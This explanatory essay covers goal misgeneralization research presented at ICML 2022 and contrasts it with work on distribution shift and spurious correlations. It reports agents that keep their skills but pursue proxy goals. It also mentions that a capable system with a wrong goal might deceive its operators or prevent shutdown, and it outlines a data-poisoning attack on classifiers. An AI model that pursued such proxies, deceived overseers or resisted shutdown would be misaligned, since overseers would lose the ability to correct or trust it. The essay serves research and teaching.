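# ICML 2022 in Baltimore: goal misgeneralization and distribution shift

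## The Baltimore conference and its place in AI safety research

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the main yearly meetings for researchers who build systems that learn from data. In machine learning, conferences do much of what journals do in other sciences. Researchers submit full papers, reviewers select some, and a paper at a large conference counts as a publication. The 39th ICML met in Baltimore from 17 to 23 July 2022. ICML announced in its *Call for Virtual Socials and Mentoring sessions* (2022) that it would meet in person again after two fully virtual years, with online participation still possible.

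Two groups of researchers at ICML 2022 in Baltimore presented work on how trained systems behave in conditions their training did not cover. The smaller group, a few researchers from AI alignment, came from the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They argued that an agent can stay competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, and that this failure deserves its own name and separate study. The other group, which was much larger, treated such failures as cases of distribution shift, an older and broader problem.

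### Reward, policy and distribution shift

An engineer building a robot vacuum cleaner could program every movement by hand or use reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. The robot receives a number, called the reward, for what it does, such as the grams of dust it has just picked up. A learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's neural network so that movements that led to more reward become more likely. The network maps sensor readings to the next movement, and this rule from situations to actions is called the policy. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in situation s, and training searches for the π with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + …].

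The "expected" in that formula refers to a range of situations, each with its own frequency. Suppose the engineer trains the robot in small flats with hard floors, where most of the dust lies under the dining table. Flats like these are the training distribution, and the homes where customers later use the robot are the test distribution. If the two match, a robot that did well across many training flats will probably do well for customers too. If they differ, which is called distribution shift, the robot may do badly in customers' homes even if it did well in training.

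If the robot is moved to a carpeted house where a dog sheds in the hallway, its wheels may snag on the carpet, so that it cleans nothing. Or it may steer expertly around the furniture to the dining table and go over the same spotless patch of floor repeatedly, because in the training flats going under the table earned just as much reward as going where the dust was. The engineer was right to base the reward on dust. Both groups in Baltimore would call this second outcome a failure under distribution shift, but they disagree about whether that description is enough.

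### The programme

Tutorials were held on Monday 18 July, the main conference ran from Tuesday to Thursday, and workshops followed on Friday and Saturday. According to an attendee's notes, the organizers announced at Tuesday's opening that there were 6,661 attendees, more than in 2019, and that 37% were students. The total may include people who joined online. *Themes from ICML 2022* (2022) reports ten parallel sessions on each of the three main days, so nobody could see more than a small part of the conference.

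*Looking ahead to #ICML2022* (Smith, 2022) listed four invited speakers, none of whom had safety as a subject. The mathematician Weinan E spoke on the theory of machine learning, the economist Guido Imbens on estimating causal effects, and Regina Barzilay and Aviv Regev on medicine and drug discovery. Barzilay came closest to distribution shift. The first models for drug discovery were adapted from models for language and images, and in the ICML abstract Barzilay attributed part of their trouble to difficult generalization and unknown biases in the data.

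Workshops are a better gauge. These are one-day meetings on a single sub-area, which researchers propose and run themselves, so the list shows roughly which topics had enough people behind them to fill a room for a day. ICML's *Workshops* (2022) has 33 entries. Three of them dealt directly with distribution shift:

- *Spurious correlations, Invariance, and Stability* took up models that rely on features with no real bearing on the answer. One of the organizers' examples was a model that detects lung disease in chest X-rays by relying on the type of scanner. They counted more than 50 closely related papers at just three recent conferences, and yet listed among the open questions how to make the notion of a spurious correlation precise.
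- *Principles of Distribution Shift* started from a complaint about vocabulary. "Distribution shift" can mean many things, and the organizers wanted to know which kinds occur in the real world and under which of them a model can generalize at all.
- *Shift happens* set out to collect new tests for image classifiers. Scores on the popular tests of unfamiliar images tracked scores on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, so closely that the organizers saw a need for harder ones.

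Four more workshops covered related areas of safety. They included one on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a network's output stays within set limits for a whole range of inputs, and one on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to fool a model. Another was on safe learning for self-driving cars, and its organizers listed robustness to distribution shift among their aims.

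The last of the four was on distribution-free uncertainty quantification. Methods in this field attach a guarantee to a prediction, for instance that a set of answers will contain the right one 90% of the time. The guarantee can hold for any model and any data distribution, but the basic version of these methods requires new data to come from the same distribution as the data used for calibration, a condition that fails under distribution shift.

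That makes seven workshops out of 33, about a fifth. Including privacy, cybersecurity, disinformation, human–machine teaming and responsible decision-making would bring the count to twelve. Most of the rest covered methods and applications such as biology, astrophysics and audio. No workshop was about alignment. Only one had interpretability in its title, and it was about healthcare. Its organizers wanted predictions that physicians could check and trust. Alignment researchers, by contrast, usually want to use interpretability to find out from a network's internal workings what it is computing and perhaps what goal it is pursuing.

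An attendee interested in failures outside the training distribution had to choose between workshops, since ICML scheduled *Spurious correlations* and *Shift happens* for the same Friday, along with the workshops on verification, adversarial machine learning and driving. Outside the workshops, Tuesday's main-conference session on trustworthy machine learning included a talk on out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging inputs unlike anything in the training data. AIhub (2022) collected posts from participants, including an invitation to a Monday discussion of robustness to distribution shift at the Women in Machine Learning event. *Themes from ICML 2022* lists robustness, distributional shift and out-of-distribution detection together as one of six themes of the week, and does not include alignment among the six. The list is an opinionated summary by someone who saw the posters on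 shift but skipped the sessions, so it is weak evidence, though it fits the workshop list.

One strand of safety did get the conference's formal recognition. ICML's Test of Time award honours a paper from ten years earlier, and in 2022, as AIhub's *ICML2022* (2022) dates it, the news came out on 20 July. The award went to the 2012 paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues on poisoning attacks against support vector machines. A support vector machine sorts items into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, by drawing the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. A poisoning attack corrupts what the machine learns from. The attacker slips an extra example x_c, with a label y_c, into the training data D and picks x_c to do as much damage as possible:

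maximize over x_c: L_val(θ*(x_c)), where θ*(x_c) = argmin over θ of L_train(D ∪ {(x_c, y_c)}; θ)

θ is the classifier's settings. The first part is the attacker's aim, a high error L_val on clean examples. The second part is ordinary training on data that include the attacker's example, x_c. Biggio and colleagues worked out how the trained boundary moves when x_c moves a little, which lets the attacker shift x_c step by step in whichever direction raises the error most.

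According to an attendee's notes, the speaker conceded in the award talk that defenders can stop the original attack fairly easily because the poisoned data points stand out from the rest. The speaker also counted more than 5,000 papers on machine learning security since 2017 and asked what future the field had with so little evidence of real attacks.

### Alignment researchers in Baltimore

The best-documented alignment contribution is the goal misgeneralization paper by Lauro Langosco di Langosco, Jack Koch, Lee Sharkey, Jacob Pfau and David Krueger. ICML gave it a spotlight talk of about five minutes in a session from 4:30 to 6:05 on Wednesday afternoon. It was also one of 419 entries in that evening's two-hour poster session. The same day's programme lists other people known for safety research, including Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch as co-authors of one talk and Dan Hendrycks as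 first author of another. A listing on the programme does not prove that an author travelled to Baltimore or that these people met.

On Monday Dorsa Sadigh and Anca Dragan taught a tutorial on agents that interact with people. Part of it dealt with inferring what a human partner wants, a central problem in alignment, although ICML described it as a matter of robotics, traffic and games.

ICML also had socials, informal meetings led by participants, which would have been the natural place for an alignment gathering. Monday's included one on quantum machine learning, one on negotiating job offers, and one called *Designing an RL system toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system able to pursue goals of any kind). The organizers of the last one wanted to brainstorm which components such an agent needs and how they fit together, and they didn't mention safety in their description.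 Wednesday's socials included a book club and a mixer for people from different subfields.

The nearest thing to a safety meeting was an online social. Wang, Tan and colleagues invited anyone interested in trustworthy machine learning, in the broadest sense (*Trustworthy Machine Learning Social*, 2022). The plan was for one hour on Zoom on Tuesday evening, with 45 minutes of structured discussion and the rest for conversation (TrustML, *Trustworthy ML Social @ ICML 2022*, 2022).

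There is no known record of a dedicated alignment event in Baltimore. The record is thin and would not include a dinner or a corridor conversation. It supports the statement that alignment had no visible place of its own in the programme, but not any account of what alignment researchers said to one another there.

### Safety events at later conferences

Alignment gained such a place at a different conference. On 26 July 2022, three days after the Baltimore conference ended, a group of researchers announced a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS, the large machine learning conference held each winter. They divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", meaning the use of machine learning to address wider risks in how people handle and deploy AI. They also offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that explained well how their work related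 to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The organizers wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier workshop at a top machine learning conference had emphasized and explicitly discussed such risks.

The claim is true only if read narrowly. Three years before the Baltimore conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) hosted a Safe ML workshop with about 100 attendees. Krakovna (2019) wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of its main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Of the workshop's 35 accepted papers, five were on long-term safety or value alignment and 14 were on adversarial examples.

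David Krueger, later a co-author of the goal misgeneralization paper, gave one of the talks, on agents that have an incentive to cause distribution shift themselves. Krakovna illustrates this with a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and wakes the owner early to make the prediction easier. So long-term safety had reached a top conference by 2019. The NeurIPS organizers could still fairly claim that their open emphasis on existential risk, with prize money attached, was new.

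Later in 2022, at NeurIPS in New Orleans, Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022) invited people working on AI safety to the *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, an evening whose suggested topics included concrete threat models and AI governance. The *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022) was planned as a day of discussions and short talks near the convention centre on 28 November. In 2023, ICML itself had a machine learning safety social on its programme, with an abstract about keeping systems "aligned with our objectives".

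By 2025, AI safety had workshops at ICML too. AIhub's *What's on the programme at #ICML2025?* (2025) lists Dragan as one of the five invited speakers in Vancouver that year. One workshop covered practical uses of interpretability, and ICML's description lists model alignment among the hoped-for benefits. Another covered technical AI governance, the tools and analysis that help people oversee AI systems. According to its event page, TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025), 225 people attended the workshop's closing social.

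*Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) reported 247 proposals for 44 places, up from about 150 proposals the year before. The accepted workshops include *Mechanistic Interpretability*, on how neural networks work inside, *Pluralistic Alignment*, and two others on the failures and the safety of AI agents. None of the 44 titles contains "distribution shift", "spurious correlation" or "robustness". Since Baltimore, the vocabulary of AI safety has replaced these terms in the workshop titles. Titles are a crude measure, however, and the older theme still appears in the workshop descriptions. For instance, the organizers of a workshop on theory and benchmarks want tests of robustness under distribution shift, according to the description that ICML published.

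Alignment researchers now hold their own meeting during conference week. The *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) took place on 6 July, the day before ICML's main conference opened, and was off the record by default. Its speakers included Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, who had co-organized a workshop on the design of experiments at the Baltimore conference.

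## The case that pursuing the wrong goal is a distinct failure

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argued in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can fail in new conditions in two different ways, even if the results are equally bad. In a capability generalization failure, the agent no longer does anything competent, like a robot vacuum that snags on the carpet. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what its reward expressed, like a vacuum that keeps going over a clean patch while the rest of the house stays dusty. They call the training reward the intended objective, and the reward the agent appears to be maximizing, judged by what it does, the behavioral objective.

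Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization as one type of out-of-distribution failure and claimed that this type has its own causes and dangers. They filed their ICML paper under robustness as well as safety.

### Why competence can make a failure worse

The argument is that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than one that has broken down. A broken-down agent would reach any particular disaster only by chance, but an agent with its skills intact can steer around obstacles on its way to the wrong place, and greater skill takes it further. Langosco and colleagues concluded that such an agent can reach "arbitrarily bad states", while incompetence carries only the risk of accidents. They had in mind systems far more advanced than the ones they trained. A highly capable system with the wrong goal might deceive its operators or stop them from shutting it down, since either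 would help it achieve almost any goal.

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) split robustness into robustness of capabilities and robustness of the goal. Treating robustness as a single quantity implies that more is always better, but Mikulik pointed out that more robust capabilities can be harmful without a robust goal. People may sometimes be better off with a system that gets completely confused in a new situation than with one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the two kinds of robustness separately.

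A companion paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), gives a clear demonstration. It used an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, skilfully avoiding obstacles but collecting penalties, even though its inputs included its own past reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually earn 0 or 1 in this game, so the agent scored much worse when it competently followed the wrong bot than when it got stuck.

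The main game in the Baltimore paper provides evidence that goal misgeneralization occurs, but could not have shown that this is the worse failure. The game gives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, so an agent with the wrong goal can't score lower than one that stands still. The claim that goal misgeneralization is worse rests on the argument above and on cases like the misleading bot.

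A correct reward also does not prevent the failure. If two goals call for the same actions in every training situation, an agent earns the same reward for pursuing either one, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the intended goal. Which goal the agent learns then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions sooner than others.

Langosco and colleagues listed two conditions that have to hold before goal misgeneralization can arise:

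- The training environment has to be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over. Otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves, and these fall apart in new conditions.
- There has to be a proxy, something that goes together with the intended objective in training but can come apart from it later.

Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost any realistic task needs varied training and offers plenty of proxies. An agent is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler than the intended objective or gives more frequent feedback. The paper's example is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced people who care more about food and love. Because the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, they show that the failure is possible in many tasks but not how often it happens.

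Image classifiers also learn to rely on the wrong features, but "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" focuses on reinforcement learning because capabilities and goals are hard to separate in a classifier. In reinforcement learning, they correspond roughly to two different things an agent can learn: how its environment works and what earns reward there.

### Where the idea came from

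The distinction predates the experiments. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described a thought experiment in which an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but rewarding the agent for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may find the blue door or navigate just as reliably to the red objects. In the second case, they wrote, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

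The researchers who produced real examples of this failure met through AI Safety Camp, where participants do safety research in teams. Langosco and a colleague with the username jbkjr described the results in a forum post of 23 June 2021, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. The group first called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure", and Langosco and Sharkey presented the work under that name at ICML 2021, as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. David Krueger joined after the first version of the paper and proposed the formal definition.

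Rohin Shah, the first author of the companion paper, suggested the term "goal misgeneralization". Langosco and colleagues adopted it for their Baltimore paper to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon and to prevent confusion with mistakes in the reward. In the proceedings version, which uses the new term, they thanked Shah only for guidance and feedback. They credited him with the term in a later version.

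### Two neighbouring problems

In reward misspecification, the reward itself is wrong. If the engineer had rewarded the vacuum cleaner for time spent under the dining table, a robot that stayed there would be doing what it was rewarded for. But the reward in the example was for dust, and the robot under the table was collecting hardly any. The score therefore distinguishes the two failures, because bad behavior scores well under a misspecified reward, while a goal-misgeneralizing agent scores badly on the reward it was trained with. The two can look alike from outside, for instance when a designer writes down a proxy that works in training and fails later.

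Mesa-optimization is a claim about what happens inside a network. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer. Its objective may differ from its training reward, and Hubinger and colleagues call the task of closing that gap inner alignment.

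Goal misgeneralization can result from such a gap, but it can also occur without one. An agent may head for the wrong place out of simple learned habits, without any internal search. Conversely, a mesa-optimizer may have the right objective and still pursue it by unwelcome means, as when a prediction system makes its own forecasts come true. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger defined objective robustness as the general problem and inner alignment as the part of it that concerns mesa-optimizers. The Baltimore paper states that its experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and its later version adds that the two problems may coincide if optimization is defined broadly enough.

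### The coin at the end of the level

The group modified games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with automatically generated levels. OpenAI researchers had built Procgen to test whether agents learn skills that work on levels they have not seen. Unless stated otherwise, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with only the pixels on the screen as input. According to the proceedings version, the behaviour was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds.

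In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For testing, the researchers put it in a random accessible place. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compared this with a capability failure, which they caused by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives.

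They then trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher shares reduced it further. The original levels had varied in almost everything except the coin's position, which was the variation needed to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

An agent that can't see the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline predicted. The coin apparently had some influence on their behavior, so it is a slight simplification to say they "learned to go right instead of getting the coin."

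### Cheese, gems and keys

In a second game, the agent was a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, so the agent learned to go to that corner and still went there when the researchers moved the cheese. They also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, and gradually enlarged that region. Performance in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere improved as the region grew, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner was by then an imperfect proxy for the cheese. It also suggests that the fix that worked quickly in CoinRun may not carry over to other games.

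In a variant of the maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random location, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases in which it had to pass through the line to get there, so it followed color over shape. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted, since a yellow line fits "reach yellow things" as well as "reach lines". According to the figure caption, the result is goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines, so the experiment is better evidence about inductive bias than about error.

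In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward and it made sense to collect them all. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already carried.

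Unlike the corner or the right-hand wall, keys are a proxy that is also a means to the intended objective, but the agent learned to pursue them for their own sake. The harm is less clear-cut than in CoinRun, because collecting spare keys mostly delays the reward. The agent loses the reward entirely only if it never opens the remaining chests.

### Walking through the wall

The group also examined *what* the CoinRun agent had learned. They had trained all the Procgen agents with an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network, the actor, chooses the next action and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. During training, actions that turn out better than the critic estimated become more likely. After training, only the actor determines what the agent does.

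To find out what the critic valued, the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also mapped which pixels influenced the estimates most, and the end wall stood out on these maps at least as much as the coin. They interpreted the maps cautiously and acknowledged that the coin might still matter somewhat.

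The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had learned to seek what the critic valued, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it after passing through. Instead, in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, the agent passed through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The reward was for the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. The researchers describe the actor as having acquired a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". So even a critic with perfectly correct values might not be enough to give the actor the right goal.

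The trial doesn't rule out that "always move right" was something like a habit rather than a goal. In training the game ended at the coin, so the agent had no experience of what lies behind the wall and may have simply kept moving right.

### A formal definition

The paper's definition gives one way to answer such questions. It builds on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which distinguishes describing a system as a device, by listing which output follows which input, from describing it as an agent, by giving the function it optimizes. An observer can then use Bayes' rule to work out which description the behavior supports.

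Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. Langosco and colleagues computed its probability under each description:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The "agent" mixture, p_agt(τ), averages how likely the trajectory τ would be if the system were pursuing each candidate goal R, weighted by how plausible that goal was beforehand, η_agt(R). The "device" mixture, p_dev(τ), does the same for fixed rules d. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for its trajectories in the new environment. We can also infer which goal the behavior points to, because the probability of each R after seeing τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

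The authors tried this out on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The candidate goals were to reach a particular square, all with equal weight. A device could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square, so a device would be unlikely to produce a long direct route to a distant square. They did not train any agents for this test but scripted four behaviors:

| Behavior | −ln p_agt(τ) | −ln p_dev(τ) | Probability of being an agent |
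|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal has moved, agent goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point, agent moves at random unless it meets its memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal has moved, agent goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The numbers are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a smaller number means a more probable trajectory. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between agent and device. For the system that goes to the old place, the odds become e^(30 − 14.1) = e^15.9, or about eight million to one in favour of an agent. For the system that moves at random, they become e^(69 − 72) = e^(−3), or about 0.05 to 1, a probability of roughly 5%. The table gives 0.0674 because it uses unrounded figures.

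The method separates capability failure from the other cases, but not goal misgeneralization from success, since the last row looks as agent-like as the second. Telling those two apart requires the other half of the definition, low reward.

The proceedings version, which has five authors, already contains all of this, including the definition and the table. Laurent Orseau ran the grid experiment but joined after ICML's deadline for adding authors, so he is only thanked in the proceedings version, though the conference slides and the later version list him as an author. The proceedings version also includes an appendix on why a training reward may be impossible to identify, which breaks off mid-sentence and was dropped from the later version.

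Shah and colleagues thought the definition was too loose in one respect, because it includes agents that act purposefully but score badly simply because they are unable to do what their designers intended. They would count that as a capability failure. Their definition therefore requires that the system *could* achieve the intended goal in the new setting. As a provisional test, they ask whether a little extra tuning would make it do so. They also dropped the restriction to reinforcement learning. Neither paper requires a goal to be represented anywhere inside the system.

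Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that their definition is limited in practice. It needs a prior over goals, and a useful one is generally hard to choose. One can list every square on the grid, but not everything a CoinRun agent might pursue. The calculations also quickly become infeasible in complex environments, and systems made up of several agents don't fit clearly into either category. Langosco and colleagues computed the two mixtures only for the grid. They based the claim that the Procgen agents pursued a goal on watching them play and on tests such as the permeable wall.

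## The case that the failure is ordinary distribution shift

Langosco and colleagues themselves count goal misgeneralization as a kind of out-of-distribution failure, so a sceptic can ask what the word "goal" adds. On the sceptic's view, moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels helped so much because the CoinRun agent had simply learned the wrong cue. Machine learning researchers have known for years that models do this, and they have three broad kinds of remedy. They can collect data in which the cue does not always predict the right answer, train for invariance so that the model ignores whatever changes between settings, or try to detect the inputs and models that are likely to fail. None of these remedies requires a view about what the model is pursuing, and they also apply to image classifiers, which few people would credit with goals.

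This argument was the working assumption of three ICML workshops, whether or not anyone aimed it at the goal misgeneralization paper: *Spurious correlations, Invariance, and Stability* (SCIS), *Shift happens* and *Principles of Distribution Shift* (PODS). Their organizers wrote about features, data and benchmarks, not goals. For example, the *Shift happens* organizers listed "short-cut learning" with adversarial attacks and corrupted images as a weakness of vision models. If the assumption is right, the standard remedies should work, and researchers at the workshops had data on how well they do.

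### Spurious correlation and underspecification

In the SCIS organizers' example, a model judges chest X-rays by the type of scanner. Suppose a hospital examines its sickest patients with a portable scanner. Most portable scans in its archive show disease, so a model that recognizes the scanner gets most answers right without looking at the lungs. At another hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone, the same model will raise false alarms. The link between scanner and disease is a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but not in general.

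Real cases are similar. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show the thin drain that doctors use to treat the condition. A classifier that relies on the drain does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

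In the extreme case, the cue and the right feature always agree in training, so several solutions fit the data equally well. This is called underspecification. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier for cows and camels whose training images show every cow on grass and every camel on sand.

| Image | Answer based on the animal | Answer based on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (in training) | cow | cow |
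| Camel on sand (in training) | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand (new) | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass (new) | camel | cow |

Lee and colleagues describe the situation with a set of near-optimal predictors:

F^ε = {f ∈ F : L_p(f) ≤ ε}

If two predictors both have very low average error on the training distribution, they give nearly the same answers on data from it. Neither more training data nor a held-out test set from the same distribution will separate them. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias, and networks tend to learn the simplest feature that works. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" are two such solutions, since they lead to nearly the same behavior on the training levels.

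### Retraining only the last layer

A hospital archive will usually include some healthy patients on the portable scanner, so the data contain at least a little evidence against the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues worked mainly on this milder problem. One of their test cases was Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%) show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

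Researchers divide such data into groups, here the four combinations of bird and background, and report the model's accuracy on its worst group. A network with ordinary training reached 98.1% accuracy on average but 74.9% on its worst group.

To test whether a similar network had learned what waterbirds look like, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and that of a network trained without any mismatched images rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

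This suggested a cheap repair. Most of an image classifier consists of layers that turn an image x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer only adds these up with certain weights to get a score for each answer. The method has three steps:

1. Train the whole network on all the data in the usual way.
2. Assemble a small set in which every group is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues took all the images of the smallest group from the validation data and the same number from each other group.
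3. Throw away the last layer, leave φ as it is, and fit new weights w on the balanced set by minimizing Σ loss(w·φ(x), y) + λ‖w‖₁, where y is the correct label. The last term penalizes large weights, which lets the new layer drop irrelevant features.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The CelebA task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up only 1% of the data. On sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy rose less, from 65.9% to 74.7%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 94.2%, as expected if a model stops using a cue that is usually right.

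This is strong evidence for the distribution-shift view, because the networks had failed badly and the researchers fixed most of the problem with a simple linear fit. However, they had to know in advance which cue was spurious and have labels for it to balance the groups. Kirichenko and colleagues point to later work that avoids the balanced set by giving extra weight to held-out examples on which the network has a high error.

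Reweighting a network's features can also fail as a repair if the right feature isn't among them. In one test, each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the researchers could not use the network's features to tell cars from trucks with high accuracy.

### Training predictors that disagree

Lee and colleagues took on the harder case, in which the training data contain no evidence against the cue. Their method requires a second set of images from the new conditions, which can include cows on sand but doesn't have to be labeled.

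In the "diversify" stage they train one network with several output layers, called heads, that share the same features. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

Σ_i L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i)

The first term is the ordinary error of each head f_i on the labelled images, so every head has to fit the training data. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Low mutual information pushes the heads towards different features, such as animal and background. Requiring only different answers would not be enough, because a head could reverse another head's answers and still rely on the same feature. L_reg keeps a head from giving the same answer to every new image.

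The "disambiguate" stage ranks the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, gets labels for the top few from a person, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. For cows and camels, one labelled cow in the desert would be enough. Most of the experiments used two heads and 16 labels.

On a version of Waterbirds with all the mismatched training images removed, the method reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained networks combined. Letting a person choose between the two independent networks raised their score only to 36.0%. The labels were of little use without the first stage because both networks were biased towards the same simple cue. With four labels, the method also beat last-layer retraining with 128.

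Results on the original datasets were weaker. On CelebA, the method scored 55.0% with or without group labels for tuning. A rival method, Just Train Twice, scored 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% without them. The new method therefore depends less on knowing the cue in advance, but 55% is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question.

Both remedies come from classification, where a label determines which feature was right. Researchers later also tested training remedies on reinforcement learning agents, for example in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

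### Real shifts and unlabelled data

Waterbirds is an artificial problem with a known cue. At PODS, Shiori Sagawa presented results on WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from a new camera. Version 2.0 added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets. According to the ICML abstract, existing methods failed to improve out-of-distribution performance on WILDS, although they had succeeded on earlier benchmarks.

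The paper behind the talk, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), is slightly more positive. It reports clear gains on two of the eight datasets, both image classification tasks. One was Camelyon17, where a model has to find tumour tissue in slides from a hospital it has not seen. Ordinary training with altered copies of the images reached 82.0% accuracy. SwAV, which first learns features from unlabelled images by grouping similar ones, reached 91.4%, and Noisy Student, which trains a model on another model's predictions, reached 86.7%.

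Methods that aim directly at invariance did worse than ordinary training on the same slides. CORAL, which penalizes differences between the feature statistics of the old and new hospitals, scored 77.9%. DANN, which penalizes features that let a second classifier tell the hospitals apart, scored 68.4%. Lee and colleagues also tested their disagreeing heads on Camelyon17 and reported 90.4%, ahead of five methods from the WILDS study, but they did not include SwAV, which had done at least as well.

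The second, smaller success was on satellite images, where the best method raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 37.8%. A model trained with the true labels for the "unlabelled" images reached 58.7%. On the wildlife, poverty, wheat, molecule and text datasets, no method clearly beat ordinary training.

These results are consistent with the distribution-shift view, since the failures on WILDS are distribution shift by any definition. But they weaken the suggestion that people know how to solve a problem because it is familiar. Sagawa and colleagues call out-of-distribution robustness "ill-posed in general", because no model can be robust to every possible shift. A designer has to say which shifts matter or provide data that reveal them.

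### Looking for the wrong cue inside the model

If engineers could see which cue a model relies on, they could catch a bad one before deployment. In his PODS talk, Jacob Steinhardt described a language model that helps people find shortcuts in data by describing how two datasets differ. The results he presented on explanations of the models themselves were largely negative.

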